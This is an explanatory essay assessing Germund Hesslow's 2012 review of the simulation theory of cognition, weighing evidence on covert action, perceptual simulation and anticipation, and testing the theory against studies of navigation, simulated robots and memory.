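# Germund Hesslow's 2012 review of the simulation theory of cognition

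## What does the simulation theory claim, and what did the 2012 review add?

The simulation theory of cognition claims that thinking is simulated interaction with the environment. On this account, the brain systems that normally move the body and perceive the world run much as they do in ordinary action, except that no movement follows and the brain generates the sights and sounds itself. Germund Hesslow, a neurophysiologist at Lund University in Sweden, proposed the theory. *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition* (Hesslow, 2012) restated it, reviewed the evidence and applied it to navigation, memory and consciousness. *Brain Research* published the article online in June 2011 and in print the following year, so it covers research up to about the start of 2011.

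Hesslow presents his simulation theory as an account of thinking in general, or at least of some very important kinds of it. Philosophers also use the name for a different theory, which holds that people understand other minds by simulating the other person's situation. Hesslow expects that the mechanism he describes is also involved when people make sense of each other.

In the laboratory, Hesslow studies how the brain learns movements. Torsten Söderbergs Stiftelse, a Swedish foundation that has funded the work, describes the basic experiment: an animal hears a tone and then gets a puff of air in the eye, and after enough repetitions the tone alone brings on a blink, timed to come before the puff. Lund University reports that Hesslow and two colleagues found evidence of a timing mechanism inside individual nerve cells. The simulation theory explains thinking using very little besides associations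 like the one between the tone and the blink, learned links by which one pattern of brain activity comes to elicit another.

### The three assumptions

Hesslow builds the theory from three assumptions about the brain.

1. **Covert action.** The frontal lobes can begin to prepare an action in the normal way and stop before any movement results.
2. **Perceptual simulation.** Other parts of the brain can set off activity in sensory cortex that resembles the activity caused by real light, sound or touch. Imagining a face is then essentially the same kind of process as seeing one.
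3. **Anticipation.** Preparing an action calls up the sensory activity that completing it would usually cause.

The theory depends on anticipation. Without it, a brain could simulate movements and perceptions, but a simulated movement would never lead to a simulated perception, and nothing like a train of thought could start. Anticipation is also the assumption for which Hesslow concedes there is little direct evidence.

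### From "going to Paris" down to a single muscle

A covert action is an unfinished action, so its content depends on how far it gets. Hesslow describes the frontal lobes as a hierarchy. The primary motor cortex is at the bottom, and its cells signal to single muscles or small groups of them, for example to bend a finger or raise a hand. Grasping and lifting an object requires many of these cells to fire in the right order. Areas further forward set that order, with help from the cerebellum and the basal ganglia, structures outside the cortex that help shape movement. Commands become more global further forward. Hesslow (2012) used drawing a triangle as an example in *Internal Simulation as a Key to Cognitive Function*, a lecture given in Lund. The top level is "draw triangle". The next level consists of getting a pen, getting paper and drawing, and the level below that consists of the horizontal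 line and the sloping ones. The bottom level is the contraction of one muscle in the forearm.

If the signal stops at an early, general stage of preparation, the covert action is abstract. In Hesslow's example, someone can imagine "going to Paris" in a single step and then picture the Eiffel Tower, without having to imagine packing, queuing and sitting down. Hesslow stresses this to distinguish his theory from the narrower idea that the brain sends its sensory areas a copy of the final command to the muscles (an "efference copy"). In his theory, every stage of preparation can trigger sensory activity, including the earliest and most general.

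It is uncertain how neat the hierarchy is. Markkula (2015), in *Answering questions about consciousness by modeling perception as covert behavior*, cites experiments in which electrical stimulation at a single point of the primary motor cortex set off whole movements that looked goal-directed, such as reaching for a particular place. This would not be expected if the bottom layer controlled only single muscles. Markkula also notes an argument that the forward areas may hold goals that must be kept for longer, without corresponding one-to-one to the levels of a task. Both points are probably compatible with the theory, which requires only that early stages of preparation can occur without the last one.

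The Paris example has a weakness. Bending a finger has a fairly definite sensory result, but going to Paris has thousands. The image of the Eiffel Tower might appear because the thought of Paris and the look of the tower have so often gone together, rather than because seeing the tower is the likely consequence of an *action*. Hesslow accepts that sensory activity can call up other sensory activity in this way, and says only that he wants to concentrate on the route through action. The two routes get harder to tell apart as the covert action becomes more abstract.

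### How one thought leads to the next

Hesslow sets out the mechanism in a simple notation. Capital letters stand for things that happen outside the brain and small letters for activity inside it. A situation S1 causes sensory activity s1. That prompts the preparation of a response, r1, which leads to the actual response R1. The response changes the situation to S2, and the cycle starts again:

S1 → s1 → r1 → R1 → S2 → s2 → r2 → R2

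Suppose now that R1 regularly leads to S2. Then r1 is regularly followed by s2, and the brain can learn the link between them. From then on r1, occurring in the presence of s1, elicits s2 directly. The person no longer has to move, and the world no longer has to change. Since s2 is the kind of activity that normally prompts r2, the process can carry on:

s1 → r1 → s2 → r2 → s3 → r3 → …

Suppose someone sitting up in bed wants a glass of water from the kitchen. The sight of the bedroom (s1) prompts a preparation to walk out of the door (r1). After the person has spent years in the house, that preparation is enough to evoke the look of the landing (s2). The landing prompts a preparation to turn left (r2), which evokes the top of the stairs (s3). The person imagines all this while still in bed. Each step depends on context, since preparing to walk through a door evokes the landing only if the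 person sees, or seems to see, the bedroom. Hesslow writes that the chain can in principle continue indefinitely, or until an external stimulus interrupts it.

Such chains can also simulate events that have never happened. Hesslow has never flown an aeroplane, but he has pulled levers, sat in front of instrument panels and looked out of aircraft windows, and he argues that he can combine experiences like these into an imagined flight. This lets an animal or a person mentally try out a whole course of action before risking it.

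### Who is running the simulation?

In the simulation theory, no inner self starts the simulation, watches it or judges the result. Such a self would need to think, and its thinking would then need explaining. Hesslow's lecture lists the absence of this agent among the theory's strengths, and argues that mainstream cognitive science brings the little man in the head back "in a new guise" whenever it explains behaviour by stored knowledge or internal models.

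Hesslow answers the objection most fully in a 2002 paper that set out the theory at length. He argues that nobody has to start a simulation, because the stimuli that set off ordinary behaviour also set off the covert kind. Anticipation accompanies nearly everything people do, so their thoughts are always a few steps ahead of events. Nobody has to judge the simulation either, because simulated perceptions evoke whatever feelings the real ones have acquired. Suppose the fourth stair in the house creaks and has woken the baby before. Preparing to step on it calls up the creak, which calls up unease, which suppresses the step. Preparing a longer stride calls up no creak, so that movement goes ahead. Each event causes the next, although the process looks like weighing up options to an onlooker and to the person in bed.

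This shows that an agent is not logically required, but it shows less about whether associations are enough to produce *sensible* thinking. At any moment a person could do dozens of things, and something has to determine which of them the brain prepares and which preparations turn into movement. In 2002 Hesslow suggested that the cerebellum might help to stop responses with bad expected results, but he left the details of how simulated outcomes guide behaviour outside the paper's scope. The lecture goes a little further, saying that a red ball prepares many responses at once, such as kicking it, catching it, pointing at it or saying "red", and that one of them "wins". The other responses remain covert actions, and they too call up simulated perceptions, which is why a person can afterwards report having thought about kicking the ball. Markkula describes a mechanism that would fit this account,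 in which groups of nerve cells representing different actions inhibit each other until one prevails, and cites evidence that the brain does select movements this way. A mechanism of this known kind might fill the gap in the theory, but the 2012 review does not try to fill it.

### Bain, the behaviourists and curare

Hesslow presents the theory as a combination of old ideas. He credits David Hume with suggesting in 1739 that the sensory parts of the mind can become active from within. The theory owes more to the Scottish philosopher Alexander Bain, whose book *The Senses and the Intellect* (1868) contains all three assumptions in some form. Hesslow quotes a passage for each in his lecture. Bain wrote that "Thinking is restrained speaking or acting", that a revived feeling occupies the same parts of the brain as the original feeling, in the same manner, and that hardly any association forms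 sooner than the one between our own actions and their effects on the senses. Bain had no way to test these ideas. Hesslow himself compares a covert action to a radio that is on with the volume turned down.

According to *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!*, a "motor theory of thought", which held that thought is a weak form of movement, dominated experimental psychology around 1900 and reached its peak with Margaret Washburn's book *Movement and Mental Imagery*. The behaviourists, who wanted a psychology of stimuli and responses without hidden mental objects, made it central to their account of thinking. Hesslow writes that his own theory could fit into a behaviourist framework.

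In 1947 the medical scientist Scott Smith had himself paralysed with curare, a poison that stops nerves from driving muscles, while a respirator kept him breathing. He could still think and understand what his colleagues were saying. Many psychologists took this to refute the idea that thinking consists of tiny movements of the tongue and lips, since the paralysis should then have stopped him from thinking.

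Endicott (2024), in *Inner speech and the body error theory*, argues that the experiment refutes less than people suppose. Smith's colleagues recorded his brain and heart but not his speech muscles, and researchers who recorded from muscles in curarised animals found some faint activity. No one checked whether Smith was talking to himself silently rather than thinking in some other way. Endicott needs these points because, on his theory, the inner voice depends partly on sensing small movements in the speech muscles.

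Hesslow's theory does not require muscle movements. He defines a covert action as one that stops inside the brain, before the stage that curare blocks. Smith's frontal lobes could still prepare actions under curare, so if the simulation theory is right, he should have been able to keep thinking, as he did. The old objection works against a theory that places thought in the muscles. But the experiment doesn't support Hesslow's theory, since nearly every other theory of thinking would also lead us to expect this result.

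A later self-experiment bears more closely on what the theory claims. *Conscious Action/Zombie Action* recounts how Simon Gandevia and colleagues paralysed themselves with a similar drug and then tried to move their limbs. They felt strong effort, as if shifting an enormous weight, and they felt movements that were not happening. A motor command can therefore have sensory effects without any movement, which fits Hesslow's theory. But when they tried to bend their fingers, they felt them straighten slightly, whereas anticipation should produce the feeling of the intended movement. The result doesn't clearly confirm the theory, but it isn't a clean test either, because the participants were trying to move rather than imagining movement.

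### What changed between 2002 and 2012

The review makes the same three assumptions as the 2002 paper, in almost the same words, and describes the same chain. It also repeats several of the paper's arguments, including that the theory needs no evolutionary leap and that it explains why "motor" structures such as the cerebellum are active during thought.

The review's largest addition is a long discussion of how people recall facts and events and how they keep something in mind for a few seconds, which the 2002 paper barely covered. Hesslow also cites studies showing that people who recall a scene while facing a blank screen move their eyes as if they were scanning the scene itself. He now doubts whether humans generally find their way by using a mental map, whereas the 2002 paper had only explained away the apparent map of a rat in a maze.

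Other material has gone:

- Patients with damage to one side of the parietal cortex, asked to imagine standing in a familiar square, could describe only the buildings on their right. When they imagined standing at the opposite end, they described the buildings they had just left out. In 2002 this was evidence for perceptual simulation.
- Rats learned to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another. After experimenters had paired one of the rewards with an aversive drug, the rats avoided the action that used to produce it, although nobody had ever punished that action. Some psychologists concluded that rats have beliefs about causes and represent their goals. Hesslow answered that the rats simulated the action and reacted to the simulated result.
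- Inner speech had its own diagram. Preparing a reply activates the areas that hear and understand speech, so a person can "hear" the reply without saying it, respond to it, and hold a silent conversation.

The review also omits the direct discussions of curare and of the inner agent. Hesslow doesn't seem to have retracted any of the omitted ideas, since in a lecture from the same year he still included slides on talking to oneself and counted the theory's lack of an inner agent as a strength. But someone who reads only the review will not find his answers to two of the most obvious objections.

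Excluding other reviews and theoretical works, the 2012 review's sections on covert action and perceptual simulation draw on twenty studies. Sixteen date from before 2002, and Hesslow had already cited ten of those in his earlier paper. The four newer ones are a brain-scanning study of pianists, a study of imagined sound, a study of sympathy, and a case study of a patient who made hand movements when asked only to imagine them. The theory's foundations had hardly been re-examined in the intervening decade, or if they had, the review does not report it.

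"Current status" therefore refers mainly to the range of findings the theory is applied to. The recent work is mostly about memory, and much of it dates from 2006 to 2008. Hesslow writes that the theory predicted these findings, and they may well follow from it. But the 2002 paper contains no predictions about memory, so judging by the two papers, Hesslow fitted the findings to the theory after others had published them.

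## How good is the evidence for the three assumptions?

Hesslow writes in the abstract that "a large body of evidence", mainly from brain imaging, supports the three assumptions. He has a lot of evidence for covert action and perceptual simulation, but acknowledges that there is "not much direct evidence" for the third assumption, anticipation. The imbalance matters because many theories of imagination accept something like the first two assumptions, and his depends on the third.

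### Imagined movements

The time people take to imagine walking through a familiar room corresponds to the time they take to walk through it blindfolded. Hesslow thinks such experiments are open to many interpretations, and he puts more weight on measurements of the brain. Ingvar and Philipson (1977) measured blood flow while people made or imagined hand movements. The front of the frontal lobes became more active in both cases, but the primary motor cortex became more active only when the hand really moved. We would expect this if the brain prepares an imagined movement normally but stops before the last stage. Blood-flow methods of the 1970s gave coarse pictures, so later scans are better evidence. Those scans also found activity during imagined movement in the areas just in front of the primary motor cortex. Pianists who imagined playing a piece used the same frontal and parietal areas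 as when they played it.

A magnetic pulse over the motor cortex can make a muscle twitch, and Fadiga and colleagues (1999) found that a weaker pulse was enough when the person was imagining the relevant movement. Hesslow concludes that imagining a movement weakly activates even the final output from the cortex. This is good evidence that imagining and moving share brain mechanisms, but it fits poorly with his own definition, in which the signal stops before it activates the primary motor cortex. Perhaps the cells there come closer to firing without doing so.

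Schwoebel and colleagues (2002) described a patient with damage to both parietal lobes who, when asked only to imagine hand movements, made them without knowing it. Hesslow says this "clearly suggests" that an imagined movement is a real one with the performance suppressed. On his reading, the damage had removed that suppression.

The patient may not have been imagining the movement in the normal way. Damage to the lower parietal lobe can reduce or destroy the ability to form accurate images of movement, according to O'Shea and Moran (2017) in *Does Motor Simulation Theory Explain the Cognitive Mechanisms Underlying Motor Imagery?* He may therefore have moved his hand because that was the closest he could get to what the experimenters wanted. He was also unaware of his movements, so his account of what he was doing is weak evidence. The case shows only that trying to imagine a movement can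 produce it, which is less than Hesslow concludes.

O'Shea and Moran criticized a related theory by the neuroscientist Marc Jeannerod, who held that imagining an action involves everything that acting does except the muscle contractions. Jeannerod thought inner plans, or representations, drive both. Hesslow's theory doesn't use representations, and O'Shea and Moran treat associative accounts like his separately. But much of their evidence concerns a claim common to both theories, that imagined and real actions use the same mechanisms.

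O'Shea and Moran conclude that imagining a movement and making it share brain regions, but that the networks are not identical. Within the supplementary motor area, for example, imagining mostly activates the front part and moving mostly activates the part behind it. Activity in the primary motor cortex during imagery is weak, and some studies don't find it. Two areas of the frontal lobe are typically more active during imagining than during real movement, which O'Shea and Moran count as evidence against a single mechanism. They add that the extra activity may come from paying attention and holding the movement back. If so, it is what we would expect from a suppressed action, and is only weak evidence against Hesslow's theory.

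The timing evidence has also become more mixed. Imagined and real durations match for automatic and rhythmic movements, but they can differ when the task is complex, needs both hands or involves extra weight. People also find it harder to respond with a hand or foot while they are imagining moving it. This could mean that the brain is suppressing movement in that limb, or only that their attention is elsewhere.

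Two of O'Shea and Moran's points apply directly to Hesslow's theory. One is that finding shared brain regions doesn't show which theory is right, because rival accounts of imagery predict the same overlap. The other is that nobody has explained how a simulation ends. Hesslow's chain can run until something outside interrupts it, but someone who imagines a golf swing usually stops when the swing is over.

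### Seeing and imagining

Hesslow hardly relies on the best-known experiment on mental images, by Shepard and Metzler (1971). They showed people pairs of drawings and asked whether both were of the same object. People took longer to answer the further one object would have to turn to match the other, as if they were rotating it in their heads. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist who denied that mental images resemble pictures, replied that people know how real objects behave and may reproduce this in their timing, whatever form that knowledge takes. Hesslow accepts that such experiments are hard to evaluate.

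Brain scans at least show where the activity is. Teams led by Stephen Kosslyn and Denis Le Bihan reported in 1993 that imagining or recalling something visual activates the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. Ishai and colleagues (2000) found that faces, houses and chairs produce slightly different patterns of activity, and that the differences reappear when people only imagine them. Later researchers used pattern-recognition software to test the match between seeing and imagining. *Multivariate cross-classification* describes an experiment in which a program learned to distinguish the letters X and O from the brain activity of people looking at them, and could then identify which letter people were imagining. Cichy et al. (2012) did the reverse, using the patterns from imagined objects to predict the patterns from seen ones.

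Hesslow's theory requires imagined perceptions to affect behavior, since each one has to prompt the next action, but brain scans do not show that they do. Finke (1979) tested something close to this. People who point at a target through prisms that shift their view sideways miss at first and then adapt, and Finke found that merely imagining the errors was enough to produce the adaptation. This result supports the theory more than another scan would, because an imagined sensation changed a real movement. Hesslow also cites evidence that people's heart and breathing rates rose in proportion to the effort of leg exercise they were only imagining.

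Fleming and Dijkstra (2026) point out in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* that scans have another weakness, because seeing and imagining could activate the same spot while using separate circuits within it. To find out whether they do, researchers have to record from single nerve cells, which they can rarely do in people. Wadia and colleagues (2026) could do so in *A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects* because doctors had implanted electrodes in sixteen people with epilepsy to locate the source of their seizures.

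The team recorded 714 cells in the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain that is important for recognising objects. The patients looked at pictures from five categories, such as faces, plants and animals, and 456 of the cells responded selectively. To find out what these cells responded to, the team ran the pictures through an artificial neural network trained to classify objects, and used the network's internal activity to place each picture at a point in a 50-dimensional space. About 80% of the selective cells (367) had a preferred direction, or axis, in this space, and fired in proportion to how far along that axis a picture lay. The team could use the firing of many such cells to reconstruct the object a patient was looking at.

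Six of the patients then imagined objects they had seen. Of the 107 axis-tuned cells the team recorded during this task, 43 (about 40%) became active again. As before, these cells fired in proportion to the object's position on their axis, and the team could also reconstruct imagined objects. Fleming and Dijkstra think 40% is probably a lower bound, partly because the measurements are noisy. They also note that a visual code explained the activity better than a code based on meaning, so the cells were not just registering what the patient was thinking about.

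This is stronger support for perceptual simulation than anything Hesslow could cite in 2011, but it doesn't quite establish his claim that imagining is "essentially the same kind" of process as seeing. Some cells fired only for seen objects and some only for imagined ones, and the team could easily tell from the activity whether a patient was seeing or imagining. The experiment also didn't test what starts the activity when a patient imagines an object. Hesslow would look for a covert action, but the patients imagined objects because the researchers told them to.

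A scanning study from the same spring, *Mental imagery and perception overlap within transmodal association networks* (Anderson, Salvo and colleagues, 2026), found less overlap in the sensory areas. In the *Science News* article *Imagination is not just replaying what we see and hear*, Bradford (2026) presented its findings as a departure from earlier work. The details below come from an earlier version of the study, *Distinct distributed brain networks dissociate self-generated mental states* (Anderson, Salvo and colleagues, 2025). Eight people each completed eight scanning sessions, producing 60.8 hours of data in total. They had seven seconds to read and imagine each of 200 prompts, such as an art studio or a couple arguing, and then rated how vivid the sights and sounds had been.

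The researchers mapped each person's brain networks separately and looked for places that were active during both imagining and perceiving. For scenes, these places lay mostly within part of the default network in six of the eight people. The default network is a set of areas that is active when people remember the past or imagine the future. For speech, the shared places lay mostly within the language network in all eight people. Both are association networks, which combine information from several senses. The neighbouring areas that process only sight or only sound contributed much less.

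The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the scans by Anderson and colleagues, activity for imagined scenes overlapped with activity for seen ones towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex, the same broad region in which Wadia's team found its cells. The tasks also differed. Anderson and colleagues note that early visual areas respond more reliably when people concentrate on fine detail, or on an object's orientation or position, whereas they asked people to imagine whole scenes. Rodrigo Braga, their senior author, told Northwestern University in *Imagination is more than sensory replay* (2026) that the idea that imagination reactivates sensory areas needs refining, but that the results don't refute it.

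Hesslow's statement that imagining "strongly" activates the primary visual cortex has held up less well. *A transformation from vision to imagery in the human brain* (2025) compared seeing and imagining in early visual cortex and found that they differ in more than strength. Activity during imagery varied along half as many dimensions, which pointed in different directions and could account for only 25–50% of the variation in the activity caused by seeing. Patients with damage confined to the back of the brain, where early visual cortex lies, typically still have vivid mental images.

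This probably doesn't refute the theory. For the person in bed imagining a trip to the kitchen, the imagined landing has to prompt a left turn, and a general impression of the landing might do that as well as a detailed one. But the further the overlap is from the sensory areas, the less "simulated perception" differs from thinking about the landing.

### People who can't picture things

People with aphantasia cannot picture a familiar face. If thinking is simulated action and perception, we might expect them to have trouble thinking. Yet Fleming and Dijkstra report that they can do tasks that seem to depend on reactivating perception, such as keeping in mind for a few seconds something they have seen, and that similar brain areas become active when they do. Fleming and Dijkstra suggest that the visual code may reactivate as it does in everyone else, but areas further forward in the brain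 do not gain access to it, or that the code may have a slightly different format, which keeps it out of awareness.

The first explanation fits Hesslow's second assumption, which concerns activity in the cortex and not what a person experiences. But it is hard to reconcile with his claim that an inner world is an "unavoidable consequence" of simulation, because the simulation would run without any visible inner world. The second explanation is compatible with that claim, but someone would have to show how a code in a different format can serve the same function. Some people with aphantasia see images in their dreams, as Öz (2026) reports in *Aphantasia*. Their brains can evidently produce images without help from the eyes, but they can't do it on purpose. Because aphantasia is a problem with *visual* imagery, someone who has it may still think in words or imagined movements.

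### Does preparing an action call up its result?

Hesslow's first piece of indirect evidence for anticipation is that nerve fibres run from the frontal lobe to all parts of the sensory cortex. A covert action could trigger a perception through these fibres, but their function is poorly understood. In monkeys, the animal's own movement also alters the response of cells that receive input from several senses, though the altered response could be a weaker one.

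Two experiments come closer to the claim. Schwartz and Black (1999) asked people to predict how far they could tilt a glass of water before it spilled, and people did better when they imagined actually moving the glass. This fits anticipation well, since preparing the movement seems to have helped them work out the result. Wexler and colleagues (1998) found that turning an object by hand interfered with mental rotation, in a way that suggested a simulated movement was controlling what people "saw" turning. Both experiments connect imagined movement with imagined results, but neither shows that the connection consists of sensory activity set off by preparing to act. A theory in which the brain uses an internal model of glasses and water would predict much the same behaviour.

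Some patients who are paralysed on one side after brain damage don't realise it. When they try to move the paralysed arm, they apparently feel it moving. This looks more like anticipation than what the volunteers who paralysed themselves with a drug felt, because their fingers seemed to move the wrong way. But these patients are already mistaken about the state of their bodies, and the feeling of movement could be part of the same mistake.

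Most of Hesslow's newer evidence for anticipation concerns eye movements. When people recall a scene while looking at a blank screen, their eyes retrace it. Laeng and Teodorescu (2002) found that people remembered a scene more accurately when their eye movements during recall more closely matched those they had made while learning it. Johansson and colleagues (2006) found that when people listened to a description of a scene they had never seen, their eyes moved to where the objects would have been, even in complete darkness.

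These findings don't show whether looking left calls up the tree, as Hesslow's theory requires, or whether people look left because they are already picturing a tree there. Hesslow says only that the results support his hypothesis "or at least are consistent with" it. Researchers can test between the two explanations by making people keep their eyes still, or look in the wrong place, while they remember. If their memory gets worse, the eye movements were helping them remember. If it doesn't, his theory could still be right, because he allows the movement to be covert, and a fixed gaze doesn't stop the brain from preparing to look elsewhere. The test could therefore support his theory much more easily than it could refute it.

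### Why people can't tickle themselves

The brain responds less to a touch that a person produces than to the same touch from someone else, which helps to explain why people can't tickle themselves. It also dampens its response to the sound of the person's own speech. If acting reduces sensory activity, it seems odd to claim that preparing to act increases it.

Hesslow replies that the damping affects the response to the real touch, which arrives after the movement, while the simulated perception comes earlier, during preparation. This removes the contradiction only if the damping starts after preparation, and he gives no timings. If the brain already becomes less sensitive while it is preparing the movement, he would have to explain how the same preparation can both excite the sensory cortex and quieten it.

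Hesslow could have made more of the finding. The usual explanation is that the brain predicts the touch from its own command to move and cancels the predicted sensation. A brain that does this has learned what its actions feel like, as anticipation requires. But anticipation also requires the prediction to take the form of activity resembling the feeling itself, which doesn't follow from the cancellation. O'Shea and Moran suggest testing whether the sensation is also damped when people only imagine moving. If it is, imagined and real actions share one more mechanism, and the brain may be simulating the sensations along with the movement, as Hesslow holds.

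### Imagining something new

Hesslow argues that a theory built on learned associations can explain more than replaying the past, because people assemble new scenes from familiar parts, as in his imagined flight. He thinks people can imagine being someone else in the same way, and use the result to predict what that person would do. The listeners in Johansson's experiment are a modest example of imagining a new scene, since nobody had shown them the scene their eyes were exploring.

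Research on learning new movements is less clear. O’Shea and Moran cite studies in which people improved at a movement just by imagining it, and others in which imagining a movement helped only if they had made it before. Hesslow could accept either result, depending on how small the familiar parts are allowed to be. If bending one finger counts as a part, nearly every action consists of familiar parts, and people should be able to imagine nearly any action. If the parts have to be larger, there should be some actions people can't imagine, but Hesslow doesn't say how large the parts are or how the brain joins them together.

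## Can the theory explain navigation, memory and the inner world?

Hesslow also supports the theory by pointing to how much it explains. Psychologists have used maps in the head to explain how animals find their way, a store in the frontal lobes to explain how people keep things in mind, and mental objects to explain what people see when they imagine. He thinks covert actions and simulated perceptions can replace all three explanations.

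### The rats that avoided the left turn

The American psychologist Edward Tolman held that rats and people form cognitive maps, stored layouts of their surroundings that they can use to plan a route. In 1949 Tolman and Gleitman trained rats in a T-shaped maze with a dark box at the end of the left arm and a light box at the end of the right. Both boxes contained food. The researchers then gave the rats electric shocks in a separate dark chamber that resembled the left box. Back in the maze, the rats went right, although they had never been punished for turning left. They seemed to have worked out that turning left would take them to a place like the one where they had been shocked.

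Hesslow explains the choice without assuming that the rat uses a map. At the junction, the rat sometimes begins to prepare a left turn. That turn led to the dark box during training, so preparing it brings back the sight of the dark box. The shocks have made that sight frightening, and the fear suppresses the turn. Preparing a right turn brings back the sight of the light box, which isn't frightening, so the rat goes right.

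Hesslow is slightly wrong to say that the rats explored the maze freely during training. Croake (1963), in *The Effect of Unrewarded Exploration Upon Maze Learning in Rats*, reports that they ran set trials and that the experimenters took them out once they had eaten. The correction probably helps Hesslow's argument, since every trial paired a turn with the box at the end of it.

Croake also describes a similar experiment by Strain, in which the avoidance was far from complete. Strain let rats explore a row of six compartments, shocked them in a copy of one of the end boxes, and put them back in the row. Of 80 rats, 53 moved away from the shock end, compared with about 40 expected by chance. They moved away more often when they started close to it, and those that headed towards it tended to turn back before reaching it. Hesslow's chain could explain this, because a rat that starts further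 away has to simulate more steps before it feels fear. But a rat with a mental map might also fear a distant danger less.

A rat acting purely out of habit would have kept turning left, because the shocks happened somewhere else and changed nothing about the turn. Experimenters use the same logic when they spoil a reward, as they did with the rats that pressed a lever and pulled a chain. According to the 2021 review *Place vs. Response Learning*, they call the behaviour a habit if the animal continues it afterwards, and goal-directed if it stops. Tolman and Gleitman's rats were goal-directed by this standard. Hesslow's explanation is attractive because it uses associations to account for goal-directed behaviour.

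### Do animals need a map at all?

The T-maze experiment can't show whether rats use a map or a chain of associations, because the rats had already made both turns and seen where they led. A route the animal has never taken is a better test. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues trained rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked it and opened 18 new paths arranged in a fan. Of the 53 rats whose choices they counted, 19 (36%) took the path that led almost straight to where the food had been, and nine took the next most popular path.

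Later researchers have mostly failed to repeat this. In *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves (2026) reviewed 47 experiments on rats, monkeys and people from 13 published studies, including the original. Subjects took shortcuts more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they favoured paths next to the one they had trained on, and in 26% they had no preference. Duvelle and Grieves think most subjects were relying on learned routines or associations.

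This favours Hesslow more than it counts against maps, since an animal could have a map and still fail to use it in a strange apparatus. Duvelle and Grieves conclude only that this maze is a poor way to demonstrate a map.

Associations can also partly replace a map. Hesslow cites a 1990 study by Chrisley, who showed how a robot could learn to predict what it would sense if it moved in a particular way. An animal that has learned that one movement takes it from a gate to a well, and another from the well to a barn, can simulate the two in sequence and anticipate the barn while standing at the gate, even if it has never made the whole trip. But it isn't obvious that the animal could take a shortcut across a field it has never crossed. If animals reliably took such shortcuts, associations between actions and views would not be enough to explain how they navigate.

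Hesslow's evidence about people includes a study by Moeser of student nurses in a complicated hospital building. (He dates it to 2009, but the journal's volume number points to 1988.) After two years the nurses still had no overall mental map of the building, yet they found their way around it well. He adds that people can sometimes follow a route in one direction but not the other. A map would let them do both, but learning what follows each turn on the way out does not teach them what follows each turn on the way back. He accepts that people may have maps and use them in some circumstances, but the study of nurses shows that people can often manage without one.

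Hesslow leaves out the best-known evidence for mental maps. In 1971 O'Keefe and Dostrovsky reported that some cells in the rat's hippocampus, a deep brain structure important for memory, fire when the animal is in a particular place. In open spaces, many of these "place cells" fire whichever way the rat is facing. A simulated view should change when the rat turns round, so these cells look more like part of a map than a chain of views.

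Recordings from rats at junctions fit Hesslow's theory better. Johnson and Redish found in 2007 that when rats paused at a choice point, activity in the hippocampus represented positions ahead of them, first along one path and then along the other. A rat therefore seems able to run through its options before it moves. But representing places need not involve simulating sights, and the recordings don't show whether a partly prepared turn triggers the activity.

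### Robots driving blind

Hesslow writes that robot experiments have shown that anticipation can guide navigation in a simple environment. He cites two, both of which he worked on, but the robot failed in the earlier one.

Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke (2001), in *Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots*, imitated a study in which people looked round a room and then walked to marks on the floor with their eyes closed, almost as accurately as with their eyes open. They simulated a small two-wheeled robot on a computer and used mutation and selection to evolve neural networks that steered it along corridors and predicted what its eight distance sensors would register next. Then they cut off the sensors for ten steps at a time and gave the network its own predictions instead. The robot mostly failed to turn when it should have. Its front sensors detected walls only at close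 range, so they were rarely active, and the networks seem to have learned to predict that nothing in front would change. Jirenhed and colleagues wrote that the result counted neither for nor against the theory.

Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow (2005), in *Internal simulation of perception*, tried again with a longer-range sensor and a simpler world of four equal corridors, each with a rod at the end to steer by. They stopped rewarding accurate predictions and instead scored each network on how well its predictions let the robot drive blind. One robot completed a whole circuit blind, taking more than 100 steps and making four well-timed turns, but many other attempts ended in a collision.

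The input this robot generated for itself hardly resembled what its sensor had registered on the same circuit. The robot made its main turn after losing sight of the rod when it could see, but had to time its turns when it was blind. The self-generated input seems to have helped it count steps. Ziemke and colleagues thought that this was perhaps not a simulation of perception in a narrow sense. Activity deeper in the network was somewhat closer to the activity when the robot could see, but they doubted whether it made sense to call that perception.

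Hesslow mentions none of this in his review. His theory requires internally generated activity that resembles perception, and the robot completed the circuit without it. The robot also kept moving, so its actions weren't covert. Still, the experiment shows that a machine can steer for a while using signals it produces itself. Robots now do this far more capably. With Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), a robot arm moves unfamiliar objects by predicting the results of possible movements, although the system predicts an abstract summary of the scene rather than the camera image.

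Another simulated robot more closely resembled the rat in the maze. In *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, Shanahan (2006) placed it among three coloured cylinders, of which it could see only the one in front. When the robot faced the green cylinder, its first impulse was to turn right. A veto blocked the movement while the network simulated what the robot would see on the right, a red cylinder. Shanahan had trained the network to treat red as bad, so the impulse weakened and an impulse to turn left replaced it. The network then simulated seeing a blue cylinder, which it treated as good, and the robot turned left.

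This is almost exactly the sequence Hesslow proposes for the rat, so the mechanism he describes can work. But Shanahan had to add parts missing from Hesslow's three assumptions, including the veto and a way of ranking actions. He also supplied all the associations in a training script, so the robot didn't have to discover them by moving around.

### Remembering and imagining

Hesslow sees no clear distinction between recalling something and imagining it. Someone who imagines walking through a familiar city is also remembering the city, and even Hesslow's imagined flight consists of remembered pieces. He therefore predicts that remembering uses much of the same brain machinery as imagining. He also predicts that, if people recall a place by covertly going there, the frontal lobes help to start the recall.

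Hesslow finds both "amply confirmed". Other researchers had found extensive evidence that the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the frontal lobes, is crucial for retrieving memories. Brain scans by Addis and colleagues (2007) and by Hassabis and colleagues (2007) showed a large overlap between the areas active in remembering and in imagining. Hassabis's team also found that patients with amnesia caused by damage to the hippocampus were much worse than other people at imagining new experiences.

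Hesslow published these predictions only after the results were known, so it matters how firmly they follow from the theory. The overlap does follow, because if recall and imagination are both perceptual simulation, they should produce similar brain activity. The prediction about the frontal lobes is less distinctive, since almost any theory in which people deliberately search their memories would involve the frontal lobes.

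The amnesic patients are harder to explain because none of the three assumptions refers to the hippocampus, so it isn't obvious why damage there should interfere with imagining. Hesslow could say that the hippocampus stores or assembles the associations. That may well be true, but he would be adding it to the theory to explain the finding. The overlap in the scans also included the hippocampus. These results are much stronger evidence that remembering resembles imagining than they are for his account of how either one works.

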